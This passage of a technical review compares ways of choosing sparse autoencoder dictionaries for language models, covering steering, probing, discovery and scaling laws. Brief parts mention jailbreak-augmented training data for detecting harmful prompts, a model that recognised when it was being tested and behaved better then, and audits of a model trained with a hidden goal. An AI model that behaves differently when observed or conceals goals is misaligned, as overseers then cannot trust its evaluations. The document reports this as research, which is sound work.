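| SAE, repeat run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered scores with those from the original run. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement appeared when they repeated the test without filtering, and they attribute it to a different sample of requests or an unstable judge. At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score by 0.25, while filtering raised it by only 0.08. Steering scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing between dictionaries.

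The filtered SAE scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the prompting and LoRA scores cover all 500. This difference matters to someone who needs a concept that the filter removed, but not to someone who can steer with any latents that work.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. To match latents to tags, they measured how often each latent fired in each post, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original test, though still below prompting. Part of this gain probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also did better on these labels than on Neuronpedia's.

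Their matching includes a filter on the output score, but removing it lowered the results only modestly, so latents that closely matched a tag usually steered towards it too. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that better detectors did not steer better. It may be because Wu and colleagues had to choose a latent for every concept, even when none fitted well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches.

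### Ninety dictionaries compared

These experiments compare latents or labels, mostly within one family of dictionaries, while Wang and colleagues compared whole dictionaries. They trained 30 dictionaries each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each set covers five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at each of six target L0 values from 50 to 820. All the dictionaries have about 16,000 latents, so the study can't show how width affects steering.

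For each dictionary, they sampled 100 latents that already had explanations and averaged their autointerp scores, calculated as in SAEBench. They steered with each of these latents on ten requests, using five to choose among six steering factors and the other five to calculate the steering score.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient, which counts pairs of dictionaries:

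$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose three dictionaries rank A, B, C on autointerp and A, C, B on steering. The rankings agree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but disagree on B and C, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, like the rank correlations in Chanin's audit. Wang and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties.

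Across all 90 dictionaries, $\tau$ was 0.298. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked the same way is $(1+\tau)/2$, so in any two of these dictionaries picked at random, the one with the higher autointerp score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ is 0.16 to 0.42, or 58% to 71% of pairs.

| Dictionaries | Number | $\tau$ | Pairs ranked the same way | p-value |
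|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 65% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | 61% | 0.098 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | 73% | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | 65% | 0.017 |
| L0 of 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| L0 of 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.074 |
| L0 of 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| L0 of 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| L0 of 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| L0 of 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

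A weak correlation can still help in choosing among many dictionaries. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, a $\tau$ of 0.298 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45. Choosing the dictionary with the highest autointerp score would then, on average, improve steering over a random choice by 45% as much as choosing the one that steers best.

Autointerp scores take much less time to compute than steering scores. Scoring 100 latents for steering took Wang and colleagues 15 to 23 hours per dictionary on two graphics cards, plus about $5 in fees for the judge. Their autointerp scores took 8 to 12 minutes per dictionary.

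### What the correlations can support

A user choosing a dictionary has already settled on a model, but 2,700 of the 4,005 pairs compare dictionaries for different models. These pairs don't seem to inflate the overall $\tau$, because the average $\tau$ within a model is slightly higher, at 0.33.

Differences between models are a bigger problem for the results at each L0. Each of these groups has five dictionaries for each of the three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare different models. If Qwen's dictionaries score higher on both measures at an L0 of 50, that alone could produce a positive $\tau$. Qwen's dictionaries did have the highest average steering score overall. The most useful comparison would be between the five architectures for one model at one L0, but that gives only ten pairs, too few to measure a correlation.

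The confidence intervals printed for the subgroups are also misleading. At an L0 of 50, the estimate is 0.54, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.37 and so doesn't contain the estimate. The interval appears to be the range that $\tau$ would usually fall in if the two scores were unrelated. The standard formula for this range gives ±0.38 with 15 items, and it also matches the intervals for the other group sizes.

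Read this way, the intervals show that the positive result at an L0 of 50 is unlikely to be chance, while the −0.22 at an L0 of 520 easily could be. So there is no good evidence that more interpretable dictionaries steer worse at high L0. The evidence that the link between interpretability and steering weakens as L0 rises is suggestive at best, given the mixture of models.

L0 could partly explain the link within each model. Autointerp scores tend to fall as L0 rises, and if steering scores fall too, the two will be correlated even if neither helps to choose between dictionaries with the same L0. When Wang and colleagues averaged over the six L0 groups, $\tau$ was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. At a fixed L0, choosing the more interpretable dictionary may therefore be only slightly better than choosing at random.

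Jørgensen and Hansen found that dictionaries with low and high L0 steered about equally well. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, which is about whether autointerp scores predict which dictionaries steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless present the two results as a contrast.

A more serious problem is that both scores use the same explanations. Wang and colleagues tested each dictionary on concepts taken from its own latents, so the test differed between dictionaries. One explanation is "various forms of the word 'energy' and related concepts in scientific contexts", which a steered text can easily include. Another is "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which is too vague to predict where the latent fires or to judge whether steering worked. Better explanations would raise both scores even if the latents were no better, so some of the correlation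 may come from the explanations. Testing every dictionary on one shared list of concepts would remove this problem.

Noise, however, usually lowers a rank correlation, and averaging over 100 latents instead of 1,000 should make an autointerp score about three times as noisy. Given these opposing effects, the true correlation could be stronger or weaker than 0.298.

The correlation might also be different for dictionaries from later layers. The Gemma dictionaries come from about halfway through each network, where Arad and colleagues found few latents with high output scores.

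### Selection by change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because most latents in a dictionary are poor for steering. They therefore selected latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. Confidence is measured from the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{(i)} \qquad\qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

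Here $p_{(i)}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token. Despite its name, $C_k$ is lower when the model is more confident. They used $k=1$, which includes only the most likely token. If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.20 to 0.80, $C_1$ falls by 1.39, from 1.61 to 0.22. If it lowers the top probability from 0.20 to 0.05, $C_1$ rises by 1.39. They preferred latents that produced large changes in either direction.

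Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't take into account which token became more likely. A latent could therefore rank high because it disrupts the model, without moving the text towards any particular concept. The table shows the average steering scores with no selection and with each method.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
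| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score. The averages in the table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The 52.52% figure may be an average of percentages calculated for separate dictionaries or architectures, which gives extra weight to low starting scores. For example, if one dictionary improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and another from 0.40 to 0.44, the average percentage gain is 55%, but the average score rises by only 28%.

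The way Wang and colleagues chose the subsets also favours the new method. For each dictionary, they formed several subsets of latents with large changes in confidence, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best. Keeping the best subset would raise the score even if the subsets were random, just as picking the best of 30 equally good dictionaries would.

If the steering scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over four random latents has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the best of ten separate groups of four would be about 0.23 above the mean. The reported gains over using all 100 latents are between 0.15 and 0.23. The real subsets overlap, so the advantage from picking the best one should be smaller than in this example. A fair control would keep the best of an equal number of random subsets. The comparison with selection by output score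 used subsets of the same size, which controls for size but apparently not for picking the best of several subsets.

After selection, the correlation with autointerp fell to −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. But this correlation is between a dictionary's autointerp score and its percentage gain from selection, which is different from its steering score after selection. Two hypothetical dictionaries show why this matters:

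| Dictionary | Autointerp | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

Dictionary A is more interpretable than B and steers better before and after selection, yet B has the larger percentage gain. Since more interpretable dictionaries tended to start with higher steering scores, dividing by the starting score lowers the correlation between interpretability and gain. The autointerp score is also an average over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show whether the selected latents are interpretable.

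The result supports the narrower conclusion that autointerp scores don't predict how much a dictionary will benefit from selecting latents. Testing whether they predict steering after selection would require correlating them with the final steering scores, using subsets of latents chosen on separate requests.

### Why activation scores can miss the effect of an intervention

Paulo and colleagues had already found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how easily a latent's effect on the output could be explained. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why activation-based scores need not predict an intervention's effect.

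One of their examples has an activation with two entries that are always equal on natural text, and an output that depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, so a linear probe predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But if an experimenter raises only the first entry, the output doesn't change. No amount of natural text could reveal this, because the two entries never differ there.

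Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction that natural text doesn't cover, many different models could produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to the intervention. Correlations, probe weights and any other score that depends only on observed activations and outputs can't distinguish these models. The same reasoning should apply to autointerp scores.

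Someone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output (for instance, the log-probability of the right answer). The formula multiplies the change in each entry by the output's sensitivity to that entry, adds up the results, and averages over prompts. Computing this takes one backward pass per prompt.

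In tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic, gradients correctly predicted whether setting a single latent to zero would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Linear probes did so in 17% to 35% of those cases.

The probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the latents never fired. The probe weights were also far too large. For latents picked by a statistical test on activations, the typical attribution was only 3% to 5% of the probe weight.

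For every model and task, removing sets of latents chosen by gradient-based attribution changed the output on new prompts more than removing sets chosen by correlation or probe weight.

The main limitation of gradients for steering is that they describe small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to the latent's largest observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that amount, the predicted size of the effect was far off for most latents. A user who plans to steer strongly should therefore use gradients only to make a shortlist, then test each shortlisted latent at the intended strength.

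### Whether to choose the dictionary or the latent first

The choice of latent probably matters more for steering than the choice of dictionary. Selecting latents by output score raised the average steering score of Wang and colleagues' dictionaries by 71% to 80%, and this comparison doesn't depend on their new selection method. By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen saw little change when they replaced low-L0 dictionaries with high-L0 ones and kept the same matching procedure.

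This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments measures how much steering scores vary between dictionaries compared with between latents in the same dictionary. The gains from selection also come partly from dropping difficult concepts. If the only latent for a required concept steers badly, selecting other latents from the same dictionary won't help, but another dictionary may have a better latent for that concept.

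A user who wants to steer with a particular concept can therefore search several dictionaries at once. The output score takes only one forward pass per latent, so the user can compute it for every latent whose explanation or favoured tokens fit the concept. The user can then steer with the few best candidates on some real requests, choose a latent and steering factor, and check the result on other requests. A dictionary's average autointerp score matters little here, because a dictionary with a mediocre average can still contain the best latent for the concept.

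## Choosing by performance on the intended task

A user who knows what a dictionary is for can test the candidates on that task and keep the best one. The user then doesn't have to decide how much autointerp, absorption or reconstruction should count, because each affects the result only as far as it matters for the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives a broader reason for such tests. A language model's true concepts are unknown, so other evidence is needed that SAEs help people understand the model. If SAEs do help, they should improve results on a real task that is hard to fake.

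Suppose a company wants to detect messages in which customers ask for a refund. It labels some messages and divides them into training, validation and test sets. It trains a classifier on the latents of each dictionary, picks the dictionary with the best validation score, and evaluates that dictionary's classifier on the test set. It also trains the best classifier it can without an SAE, to check whether any of the dictionaries is worth using. If the classifier using the best dictionary scores 0.90 and the one without an SAE scores 0.95, the company should probably use the one without an SAE.

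### Detection on 113 datasets

Most of the evidence on task performance comes from detection. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The standard probe is logistic regression on the whole activation vector, while an SAE probe uses latents instead. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on the 113 yes-or-no tasks now used in sae-probes, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used activations at the last token of each text, taken from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, picked by the same rule as in sparse probing. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

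They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then asked how much a user would gain from having SAE probes available as well as the baselines:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines})$$

In both terms, "best" means best on the validation data, since a real user can't see the test results before choosing. If logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88, the user picks the SAE probe and $\Delta$ is −0.02.

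With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because ordinary probes do well when data is plentiful. They thought SAE probes might do better in harder conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less prone to overfitting.

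| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Translated or altered test texts, 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

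The scarce-data test put SAEs at a slight disadvantage. With very few examples, several methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties by choosing the SAE probe, even though it might do worse on the test data. But SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared test scores directly. For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

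Distribution shift can worsen a latent's performance. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test texts because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its written explanation mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not indicate that the latent was limited to English.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% once they included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so the drop may come from only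 five datasets. Even so, it is a good reason to give the baseline the same information as the SAE.

### The width and L0 that suited detection

To choose among dictionaries, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 and averaged the test AUC over the 113 datasets. A higher L0 gave better probes. Width hardly mattered, though narrower dictionaries did very slightly better. They therefore used the highest available L0 at widths of 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.

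Someone choosing by autointerp would tend to pick a wide dictionary with a low L0. For detection, the low L0 would have reduced accuracy and the extra width would not have helped.

The researchers acknowledge that they used test scores for this choice, which leaks some information from the test set. The leak should favour the SAE probes, so it doesn't weaken the finding that the probes lost. The leak would have been a serious problem if the probes had won narrowly.

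The same tasks were less useful for choosing an architecture. On SAEBench's dictionaries with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, newer architectures did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chanin found that variants of one architecture were hard to distinguish even with sae-probes. Task tests can therefore be inconclusive, as autointerp comparisons can.

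### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower test, on detecting prompts in which a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They expected a probe with only a few latents to rely on the concept itself rather than accidental cues, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. The researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were absent from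 training.

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. SAE probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A user who tested only familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

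*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of a probe's margin (how far its output was from the decision boundary) and the other 74% was in the SAE's error. Removing the latents most closely aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations. Running an existing probe on each candidate's reconstructions is therefore a quick first check before choosing latents.

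Smith and colleagues also took Gemma Scope's SAEs, which had learned from general text, and trained them further on chat conversations. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. In some versions, they first reset a share of the latents. These versions could score lower on autointerp than the original chat-model dictionaries but still detected harmful intent better, so someone choosing by autointerp could have kept the worse detector. The researchers suggest that the reset latents were less readable because they had less training.

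The autointerp score in this comparison gave more weight to latents that fire often. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted score next to the unweighted average, because a dictionary could otherwise score well with thousands of interpretable latents that rarely fire, even if a few uninterpretable ones did most of the reconstruction. The weighted score is closer to the task of a user who has to interpret whichever latents are active on a typical prompt.

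The experiment covers one concept in one model, and the linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best tie it. The SAEs also helped the linear probe indirectly. Early in the project, a latent for question marks separated the two classes well, which revealed that only the harmless data contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental cues before the final comparison, and they say they might never have noticed the missing questions without the SAE.

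The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, at least in the short term. It would not have done so on this result alone, but other groups had found that simpler methods also outperformed SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering. Smith and colleagues still planned to use SAEs, for example to explore puzzling model behaviour. They recommended that future SAE research focus more on the flaws that limit SAEs on real tasks and less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

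### Whether the tests were fair to SAEs

In the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, one reader doubted that even an ideal SAE, whose latents each matched a true feature of the model, would do well on Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. If so, a sparse probe for it would fail even with a perfect dictionary.

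The reader also objected to using the same layer for every task. A concept might have its own latent at layer 12 but be spread across many latents at layer 20, and a probe limited to 16 latents can't add up many weak signals the way an ordinary probe can. Another participant agreed that this somewhat favours ordinary probes but expected it to make little difference, though nobody in the discussion had tested it.

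These objections matter for judging whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but much less for choosing a detector, since a faithful dictionary that detects refund requests badly is still the wrong choice. The point about layers is still useful in practice, because a user can include dictionaries from several layers among the candidates.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more strongly for choosing by task. The team wrote that it would have progressed much faster on SAEs in 2024 if it had measured success on tasks instead of by sparsity and reconstruction. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested and then behaved well. Subtracting a direction for this awareness raised the measured rate of bad behaviour from 0% to about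 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE.

SAEs are now one of several options for detection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions them alongside attention and moving averages as ways to improve on a simple linear probe.

### Searching for concepts that nobody has named

The main reply to the negative results is that the experiments tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in detection, steering and unlearning, the user names the concept in advance. They think SAEs are better suited to discovery, where the user wants to learn which concepts matter. An ordinary probe can learn to detect sarcasm from labelled examples, but someone must first think to look for it. Google DeepMind similarly described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but recommended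 a purpose-built dataset when researchers have a clear thing to study.

Their main example is Movva and colleagues' study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. Movva is an author of both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

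Discovery also changes which flaws in a dictionary matter. Once a latent has suggested the concept "protests", the researcher can discard the latent and have people or a language model label the headlines for protests. Peng and colleagues note that an unreliable latent then does less damage, because the new labels show whether the concept predicts clicks. In detection, the latent itself labels the headlines, so every protest headline it misses is an error.

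Readable and specific latents matter more for discovery than for detection. In an example that Peng and colleagues take from Anthropic's research, a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model was planning the rhyme, which a latent for animals in general would not have shown. It therefore makes more sense to choose a dictionary by its autointerp score for discovery than for detection, provided that the score's controls are hard enough that vague explanations score poorly.

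But researchers can only use labelling to rule out wrong hypotheses. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept that matters, they get no hypothesis about it to check. A test of discovery therefore has to measure which concepts a dictionary misses as well as whether its suggestions are right.

### Scoring discovery directly

The simplest score is the number of a dictionary's hypotheses that hold up on new data. New data is essential because the search tries so many latents. If none of 16,000 latents predicted clicks, about 800 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE to generate hypotheses and then applies statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. To compare two dictionaries, a user could take the 20 best hypotheses from each and test them on the same held-out headlines. If 14 hold up for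 one dictionary and 9 for the other, the first is probably better for this purpose, although with only 20 hypotheses each, the difference could still be due to chance.

To measure what a dictionary misses, researchers can check whether it finds concepts that they already know. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this controlled rediscovery. The researchers withheld known concepts, such as "person" and "toilet", from the training of SAEs for vision models, then looked for latents that matched them. One of their scores is

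$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of classes with } \max_i \text{AP}_{i} \geq \tau}{\text{number of classes}}$$

Here $\text{AP}_i$ is the average precision of latent $i$ for a class. It is high when the images that activate the latent most strongly belong to that class. If 62 of 100 classes have a latent whose average precision reaches the threshold $\tau$, coverage is 0.62.

The researchers chose their SAE by its score on the training split and reported results on the validation split. Two older methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, also scored well on the standard metrics, but the researchers judged the SAE's concepts more visually consistent. The comparison therefore depended partly on visual judgment, even though the test was built to measure discovery.

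Two groups had tried similar tests on language models in 2024. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether latents matched facts about the board in models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where the position of every piece is known. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from labelled sentences for the task of working out who receives an object, and judged SAEs against it. These tests have known answers, but they cover only board games or one kind of sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating their probing experiments on board-game models, which could show whether even the true features would beat an ordinary probe.

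Sparse dictionaries can also be used to discover flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text but didn't match many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. When they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label 25% of the time. In another dataset, a latent that separated human from AI-written text fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about how AI writes.

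Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find both flaws also. For the punctuation flaw, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most. In *Takeaways*, they write that the SAE was still considerably easier to use, and that their baseline might miss a flaw that was only the second or third best predictor of the label. They suggest a benchmark that gives people a short time to do many such investigations. A user could build a small version by planting known flaws in a dataset and counting how many an analyst finds in an hour with each dictionary.

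Audits of language models could also show which dictionary is most useful. Google DeepMind cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) runs a similar test with an AI investigator, which gets one extra tool at a time. Some of these tools use SAEs, and others only change how the investigator prompts the model. Researchers could use the same design to compare dictionaries by changing only the SAE and keeping the investigator and the models fixed.

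Some kinds of discovery are harder to score. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes using SAEs to find concepts that tend to occur together in a collection of texts, without using labels. An analyst can confirm that a reported pair occurs together, but has no list of the pairs the dictionary missed.

### How a task-based choice can go wrong

A test can be too narrow for the intended task. The "living room" latent would have been an excellent choice for English data but a poor one for a service with French users. Label errors can also mislead. On the CoLA sentences whose labels the three language models rejected, the single grammar latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, and both did better than logistic regression. The training labels were also unreliable, and a more flexible probe can learn their errors. Ranking the methods only by agreement with the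 original labels would have hidden the single latent's advantage. Before scoring any candidates, it is worth reading a sample of the examples on which they disagree.

Selection also inflates the winning score, as it does with autointerp. The smallest test sets in Kantamneni and colleagues' study had 100 examples. If half are positive and the true AUC is 0.90, the standard error is about 0.03. The best of 30 equally good dictionaries could score about 0.06 above their average if their errors were independent, and less if they were tested on the same examples. With 1,945 examples, the average test set size in the study, the standard error is below 0.01. Someone with only 100 labelled examples should therefore compare a few candidates instead of 30.

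A test can also stop measuring the real goal over time. Google DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to tasks too, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying. It recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their own test could mislead them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, replies that this doesn't tell researchers how to notice when a test has stopped measuring the goal. For a deployed detector, a partial answer is to label a fresh sample of real inputs every few months and again compare the chosen dictionary with the runner-up and the ordinary probe.

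Finally, a dictionary that performs best on one task may be a poor choice for another. The high L0 that helped detection gives someone exploring the model more latents to read on every token. Training on chat conversations helped with harmful prompts, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit on legal documents or code. A user with several tasks can choose a dictionary for each, unless the results must refer to the same latents. If one dictionary has to serve every task, the user needs a test for each, and those tests can disagree just as the general metrics do.

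## How widths, sparsities and architectures have been picked since 2024

Teams that train dictionaries for other people can't test them on the intended task, because every user will have a different one. Since 2024, teams building the largest collections have mostly chosen settings based on reconstruction error, compute requirements and the results of earlier papers. Several also measured how interpretable their latents were, but none gave an autointerp score as the reason for choosing a width, an L0 or an architecture.

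### Scaling laws at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the ReLU architecture with a fixed L1 penalty, so they didn't set L0 directly. They treated a lower training loss at that penalty as a sign of a better dictionary. They measured how the loss fell with more compute and used this scaling law to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. The loss was a poor guide to how much of that dictionary would be usable, since most of its latents were dead.

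Gao and colleagues also used scaling laws for their GPT-4 dictionaries, but replaced the L1 penalty with TopK. They chose TopK because it sets L0 directly, avoids shrinkage, reconstructs activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and removes weak activations that make a latent's examples look mixed. The last reason concerns readability, but the evidence for it came from simple word patterns, not an autointerp score. Gated SAEs reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same width, so direct control of L0 may be why Gao and colleagues chose TopK over Gated SAEs.

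"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used 16 million latents for GPT-4 because a model that capable was expected to need a large number of features. Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and about twice the computation per token, which roughly triples the total computation.

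To describe how width and sparsity together affect the error, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained after training has converged, $n$ is the width and $k$ is the number of active latents. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became. Putting in two widths and two values of $k$ gives these errors:

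| Width | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million latents | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The error falls as width or $k$ increases, so minimising it always leads to the widest and least sparse dictionary that the builder's budget allows. At 1 million latents and a $k$ of 32, quadrupling $k$ lowers the error more than making the dictionary 16 times as wide. Such a scaling law can predict the error for a given width and $k$, but it can't determine how much sparsity to give up.

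Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reconstruction was not the real goal and added four measures: the effect on the language model's predictions, detection of known concepts, word-pattern explanations, and how few of the model's predictions each latent affects. All four generally improved with width, which supported training a very wide dictionary, but they did not all improve in the same direction as $k$ changed, so they did not settle the choice of $k$.

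### Gemma Scope and its many L0 values

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) left the choice of L0 to the user by releasing several dictionaries with different L0 values for each combination of layer, position in the layer and width. Training the more than 2,000 dictionaries took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Users can choose a dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and one with about 16,000 or 131,000 at every layer of Gemma 2 9B. One middle layer of each model has seven widths, from 16,000 to 1 million. With about five L0 values per width, that layer has roughly 35 candidate dictionaries.

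Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0, which suggests using the widest practical one. But because of feature splitting, wide dictionaries don't always use their extra latents to represent new concepts, and Lieberum and colleagues considered it unclear whether this helps or harms later uses. They released seven widths at one layer, six of them (16,000 to 524,000) as a matched set, so that others could study the question. Most other layers have only two widths, probably because of limited compute, although this is an inference.

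Gemma Scope gives two reasons for using JumpReLU. It had a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the alternatives, and unlike TopK, it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Interpretability could not have decided the choice, because in tests on dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, human raters found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable, and simulation scores barely differed.

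Lieberum and colleagues mainly measured fidelity by delta loss, the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Unlike loss recovered, delta loss doesn't depend on how much zeroing the activation would raise the loss. It does vary with the text, and the dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a collection of multilingual parliamentary texts, and best on formulaic mathematics problems. They suggest that the mostly English training data explains the Europarl result. Users working in other languages would therefore benefit from measuring delta loss again on their own text.

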